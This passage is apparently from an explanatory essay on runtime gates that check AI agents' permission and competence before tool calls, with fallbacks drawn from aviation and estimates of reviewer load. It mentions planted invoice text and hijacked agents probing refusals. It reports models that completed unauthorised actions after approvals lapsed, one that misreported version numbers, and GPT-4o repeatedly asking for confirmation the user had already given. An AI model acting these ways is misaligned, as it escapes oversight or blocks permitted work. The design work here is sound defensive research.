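5. Decide. The gate allows the action if permission and competence each meet their own minimum standard. Otherwise it sends the action to someone who can resolve the problem.
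6. Recheck at the moment of execution. The gate confirms that this is the call it tested and that the approval and the facts behind it still hold.
7. Record the reasons, for allowed actions as well as refused ones.

*Soteria* (2026), a system that enforces written specifications on agents, follows part of this sequence. Before each tool call, it checks the tool's requirements, then whether the call, combined with the agent's earlier actions, would break a policy.

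### Why permission comes first

The order matters partly because it affects how much time or compute the checks use. Suppose one check uses c₁ per action and stops a share s₁ of actions, while another uses c₂ and stops a share s₂. Running them in that order uses c₁ + (1 − s₁)c₂ per action on average, and the reverse order uses c₂ + (1 − s₂)c₁. The first order therefore uses less when c₁/s₁ is less than c₂/s₂.

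In the earlier invented example of 1,000 actions, the permission check stopped 5.5 per cent of them and the competence check 13.6 per cent. If the permission check takes a millisecond and the competence check two seconds, the permission check should run first even though it stops fewer actions. But this order saves only about 110 seconds out of 2,000, because most actions pass the permission check and still need the competence check.

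A better reason to check the supplier list first is that a failure there is conclusive. If the supplier isn't on the list, no later finding can bring the payment within the mandate, so there is no point in asking a model what the user meant.

The order also limits the damage from planted text. The hard limits use only structured values, so an attacker can't get around them with a persuasive argument. The model that judges scope should not read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's checker doesn't, and neither does the authorisation model in *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The competence check has to read the invoice, including any hidden notes, but it runs after the permission check, so a note that fools it can only release a payment that was already permitted.

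The competence score must also be kept from the model that judges scope, because that model might treat skill as a sign of permission. If an agent has no right to open a confidential file, the gate must not pass the file to another model to find out how well the agent would have read it.

Bensalem and colleagues base a similar order on when information becomes available. A robot's instructions and rules exist before it looks at the building, the state of the building is known before it moves, and its movements can be checked only as they happen. The invoice agent fits this order less well because it must read the invoice before it can propose a payment.

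A gate should usually finish all its automatic checks before it contacts anyone. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, gives a reason only for the first gate that an action fails. That is enough to justify a refusal, but if checking stopped there, an invoice with two problems could go to the finance director for the first, come back approved and then fail because of the second.

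### The four invoices at the gate

| Invoice | Permission | Competence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, 1,200 euros, listed supplier | Pass | Pass | The agent pays after the final recheck |
| Handwritten, 1,400 euros, listed supplier | Pass | Fail | A clerk reads the amount |
| Typed, 7,400 euros, listed supplier | Fail | Pass | The director decides whether to approve the payment |
| Handwritten, two currencies, about 9,000 euros, unlisted supplier | Fail | Fail | A clerk works out the amount, then the director decides on the supplier and the sum |

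When the clerk corrects an amount, the correction creates a new call, which starts again at step 1. Otherwise, a clerk who read an invoice as 7,400 euros could send a payment that the mandate doesn't allow.

For the last invoice, people deal with the problems in the opposite order to the gate, because the director can't sensibly approve a sum until someone has read it reliably.

### Different remedies for different refusals

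The director can grant a missing permission, but that won't make the handwriting legible. A lack of competence therefore calls for someone more able, such as a clerk, a specialist or a better-tested agent. Another agent would need its own permission for the work.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian sort refusals by what is missing:

- If a required detail is missing, such as which Sarah should receive a bonus, the agent asks for that detail.
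- If the agent can't confirm a fact, it makes one limited check and then hands the task to a person.
- If nobody has approved a binding action, the agent states exactly what it will do and asks for approval.

None of these covers an agent that has all the facts and the authority but does the job badly, so a joint gate needs a separate route for that case.

In tests with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server operations, the scheme blocked 88 to 91 per cent of the hazardous actions, and the agents completed 75 to 92 per cent of the authorised tasks. Written instructions alone had less predictable effects. They reduced GPT-4o's completion of authorised tasks from 79 to 4 per cent, because the model kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one accounts for about 4 percentage points of the completion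 rate.

An agent that receives only "denied" also can't tell whether to try again. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) instructs its supervisor to retry once or twice after a timeout but never after a permission refusal. After a refusal, the agent may use another source or report that the information is unavailable. The other source needs its own permission check, or the instruction would encourage the agent to work around the refusal.

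In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much the explanation matters. They blocked four small open models from taking actions that a recent change had made unsafe, so every retry was a mistake.

| What the agent received after the block | Share of blocks followed by an unsafe retry |
|---|---|
| Notice that the record had changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
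| The same notice, with the current record | 26.6% |
| Notice that a required condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

The gate blocked the retries too, but each one takes time and may create another request for a person to handle. Explaining a refusal can also help a hijacked agent look for a way around the gate. The company could therefore tell the agent which condition failed and keep detector scores and thresholds only in the log.

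Other software needs the reason in a fixed form. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) gives each problem a code with a default response. The gate denies a call outside the authorised set of tools, but sends the call to review if it can't judge it because the current set is unavailable. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent, sending the decision to a named authority and resuming only when that authority answers. CORA, the risk-control system for phone agents, chooses between asking the user to confirm, having the agent reconsider and aborting.

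Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend recording the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the remedy and its outcome. The company also needs to record allowed actions so that it can check whether any in a sample should have been blocked.

### When the grantor cannot judge the work

The person with authority to approve an action may be unable to tell whether it is correct. For example, a managing director can authorise a change to the company's live database without understanding the commands involved. The approval is valid, but it is not evidence that the commands are right. A database engineer can assess the commands but may have no right to accept the risk for the company.

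The engineer should report whether the commands do what the request calls for and what could go wrong, and the director should decide whether to go ahead. Shajari likewise treats an evaluator's assessment as evidence, never as authorisation. The assessment would identify the exact action, the evaluator, the estimated harm and when the assessment expires. The gate could then check at execution that the assessment and the approval concern the same action. Shajari's prototype does not yet include this.

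If no engineer is available, the director can still judge how much the company could lose and whether a tested backup exists. The director might approve a trial on a copy of the database rather than the live one.

### Approvals that go out of date

Minutes or hours may pass between an approval and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had not covered, although nothing had changed in between. For example, Cursor displayed a command but left out some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval still worked after something had changed. In OpenClaw, for instance, a user's approval to run a script remained valid after someone had rewritten the script. Fixing the exact call at step 1 prevents the mismatches, and the recheck at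 step 6 catches the changes.

Agents often fail to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while the agent was working. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the models instead had a tool to look up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 runs and completed 2 unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12 runs and completed 22 unauthorised actions.

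Version numbers let a gate reject outdated approvals without relying on the agent. In Shajari's system, each state of an agent's authority has a number called an epoch. Suppose the gate approves a share order under epoch 41 and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which advances the epoch to 42. When the order reaches the front, the gate rejects it because its epoch is out of date, and the order must go through full authorisation again.

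An approval can also lapse while the agent's general authority stays the same. For example, a compliance officer might withdraw clearance for one $8,000 order even though the agent is still allowed to trade up to $10,000 per order. Shajari proposes a separate version number for such conditions, so the epoch doesn't have to change, but the prototype checks only the epoch.

The gate must also avoid combining facts from different approvals. Suppose the director approves an invoice, and the supplier then sends a corrected version. The director approves the corrected version but later rejects it, without withdrawing approval of the original. If the gate checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the corrected version, both checks pass, although no approval in force covers that version. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition.

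### The cost of blocking on every change

Many changes don't affect whether an action is safe. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes to publish a data snapshot after reading that it passed validation. Either an auditor's note or a failed validation would change the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation would make publication unsafe.

The researchers tested different rechecks on 16 kinds of operation in a real database, and forced a change into ten of every eleven trials.

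| Recheck at execution | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe actions, share of all trials | Safe completions, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Has the record the agent read changed? | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The totals depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so a working system could have very different ones. In a more realistic test with 16 other programs making changes, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8 per cent of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5 per cent when seven tenths were.

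Checking conditions works only if someone has listed them all. The condition check let through all five kinds of hazard that its rules did not cover, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it. The version check stopped three of the five. A company could therefore check conditions for routine payments, where it knows which conditions matter, and use version numbers for unusual actions.

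The gate must record the version number itself rather than rely on the model to report it. In 44 per cent of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. The check passed if a dangerous change happened to advance the record to the number that the model wrote. Across three models, relying on their numbers led to unsafe actions in 4.9 per cent of decisions, compared with none when the software kept the number.

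The recheck and the action also have to be a single operation, or another change can happen between them. This is difficult when one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action, and the payment service uses it up as it pays. If the director withdraws approval after the reservation has been issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. The extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

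### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing an action before a task begins usually leaves things as they were, but refusing one halfway through may leave the task partly done. Suppose an agent has taken 4,000 euros out of one account and is about to pay it into another when its grant expires. If the gate blocks the second step, the money is in neither account. Alexey Grigorev's data loss also followed an interruption, when he stopped Terraform partway through.

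Aircraft engineers face this problem constantly, because a flight computer can't stop. They usually pair a complex controller with a simple one they trust. Crenshaw (2008) traces this approach, called the Simplex architecture, to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses a sorting example to explain how a system can fall back on verified software. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified program checks that the result is in order. The fast program can rearrange the items but can't add, remove or alter any. If its result is late or wrong, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct and usually fast.

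A flight computer often can't determine whether a command is the best one, but it can check whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards, so it rejects only commands that might make recovery impossible. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller for normal use and a second one based on the older 747, and the normal controller has to keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the simple controller can always return to safety. The boundary of this region determines when to switch to the simple controller.

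The ASTM F3269 standard applies the idea to aircraft functions too complex to certify in the usual way. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, list its main parts as a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The complex function may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) allows a person to serve as the recovery function.

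### A safe fallback for a software agent

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt Simplex to agents built on language models as still an open question. An aircraft's recovery region follows from physics, but no equation describes which states of a company's accounts are recoverable. The monitor is also harder to build. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that a monitor whose decisions involve uncertain judgements may be as hard to assure as the function it supervises. This applies to any gate that uses a language model to judge scope.

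The fallback itself can be simple, because it doesn't have to do the agent's job. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that an agent that diagnoses faults in safety-critical equipment could fall back to watching only, to reducing the equipment's output or to calling a person. The invoice company might use these fallbacks:

| Situation when the gate stops the agent | Fallback |
|---|---|
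| No payment has started | Leave the invoice unpaid and put it in the clerks' queue |
| The payment is waiting to be sent | A fixed program cancels it |
| Money has left one account but not reached the other | A fixed program completes the transfer or returns the money |
| The bank has not confirmed the payment | A fixed program checks the bank's records once, then a clerk takes over |

Applied to agents, the rule from aviation means that the gate should allow a step only if the fallback could still finish or undo the task afterwards. The gate should allow the withdrawal only once it has reserved permission to complete the transfer or return the money. That permission has to remain valid even if the agent's own grant expires.

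Doing nothing is safe only for a while, since an unpaid invoice eventually incurs a late fee. A clerk can serve as the fallback only if one will respond in time. If a half-finished transfer causes harm within ten minutes and clerks take an hour to reply, the company needs an automatic fallback or should not let the agent start the transfer.

Agents can use a fallback that someone has authorised in advance. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, three commercial models fixed a program and prepared to publish it, but the owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish to the live site. The gate refused, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a test site instead. The instructions named that site as the alternative, and the agent had separate permission to publish there.

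### How many actions reach a person

Suppose the 1,000 actions in the earlier example, 90 of them bad, are one day's work, and the company can choose between two settings for the competence check. The strict setting, used in that example, misses 30 per cent of the actions beyond the agent's competence and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the others. A looser setting misses 50 per cent and wrongly blocks 3 per cent. The permission check is the same under both settings, and the errors of the two checks are independent.

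| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that go to the director | 55 | 55 |
| Actions that go to clerks | 136 | 58 |
| Actions that go to both | 12 | 6 |
| All actions that reach a person | 180 | 107 |
| Sound actions among them | 107 | 45 |
| Bad actions that get through | 18 | 28 |

At three minutes per action, reviewers spend about nine hours a day under the strict setting and a little over five under the loose one, counting each action once. The strict setting sends 73 more actions to reviewers and stops 10 more bad ones, so stopping each extra bad action takes about seven more reviews. If a review costs 5 euros, the strict setting is worth it when a bad action costs more than about 36 euros. This assumes reviewers catch every bad action they receive. If they catch 60 per cent, the threshold rises to about 60 euros, and approval fatigue could raise it further.

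Separate routes for refusals make the load more manageable. The director receives 55 actions under either setting. If the gate reported only "denied" and sent every refusal to the director, the director would have to look at all 180 under the strict setting.

Measured error rates imply similar or heavier loads. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's gate blocked 90 per cent of hazardous actions with GPT-4o, and 92 per cent of authorised tasks went through. If every action that did not run went to a person, the company's mix of actions would produce about 157 referrals a day. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 75 per cent of authorised tasks, there would be about 309, most of them sound actions, because the company has ten sound actions for every bad one.

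A check that takes almost no time to run can still waste reviewers' time. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that took 7 millionths of a second per task, compared with 3.6 seconds for the model. In one experiment, the monitor stopped 186 tasks, of which the agent would have got 100 wrong. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers, because the agent failed 70 per cent of the time. Before a company gives reviewers a queue of stopped actions, it should compare the queue with a random sample of the same size.
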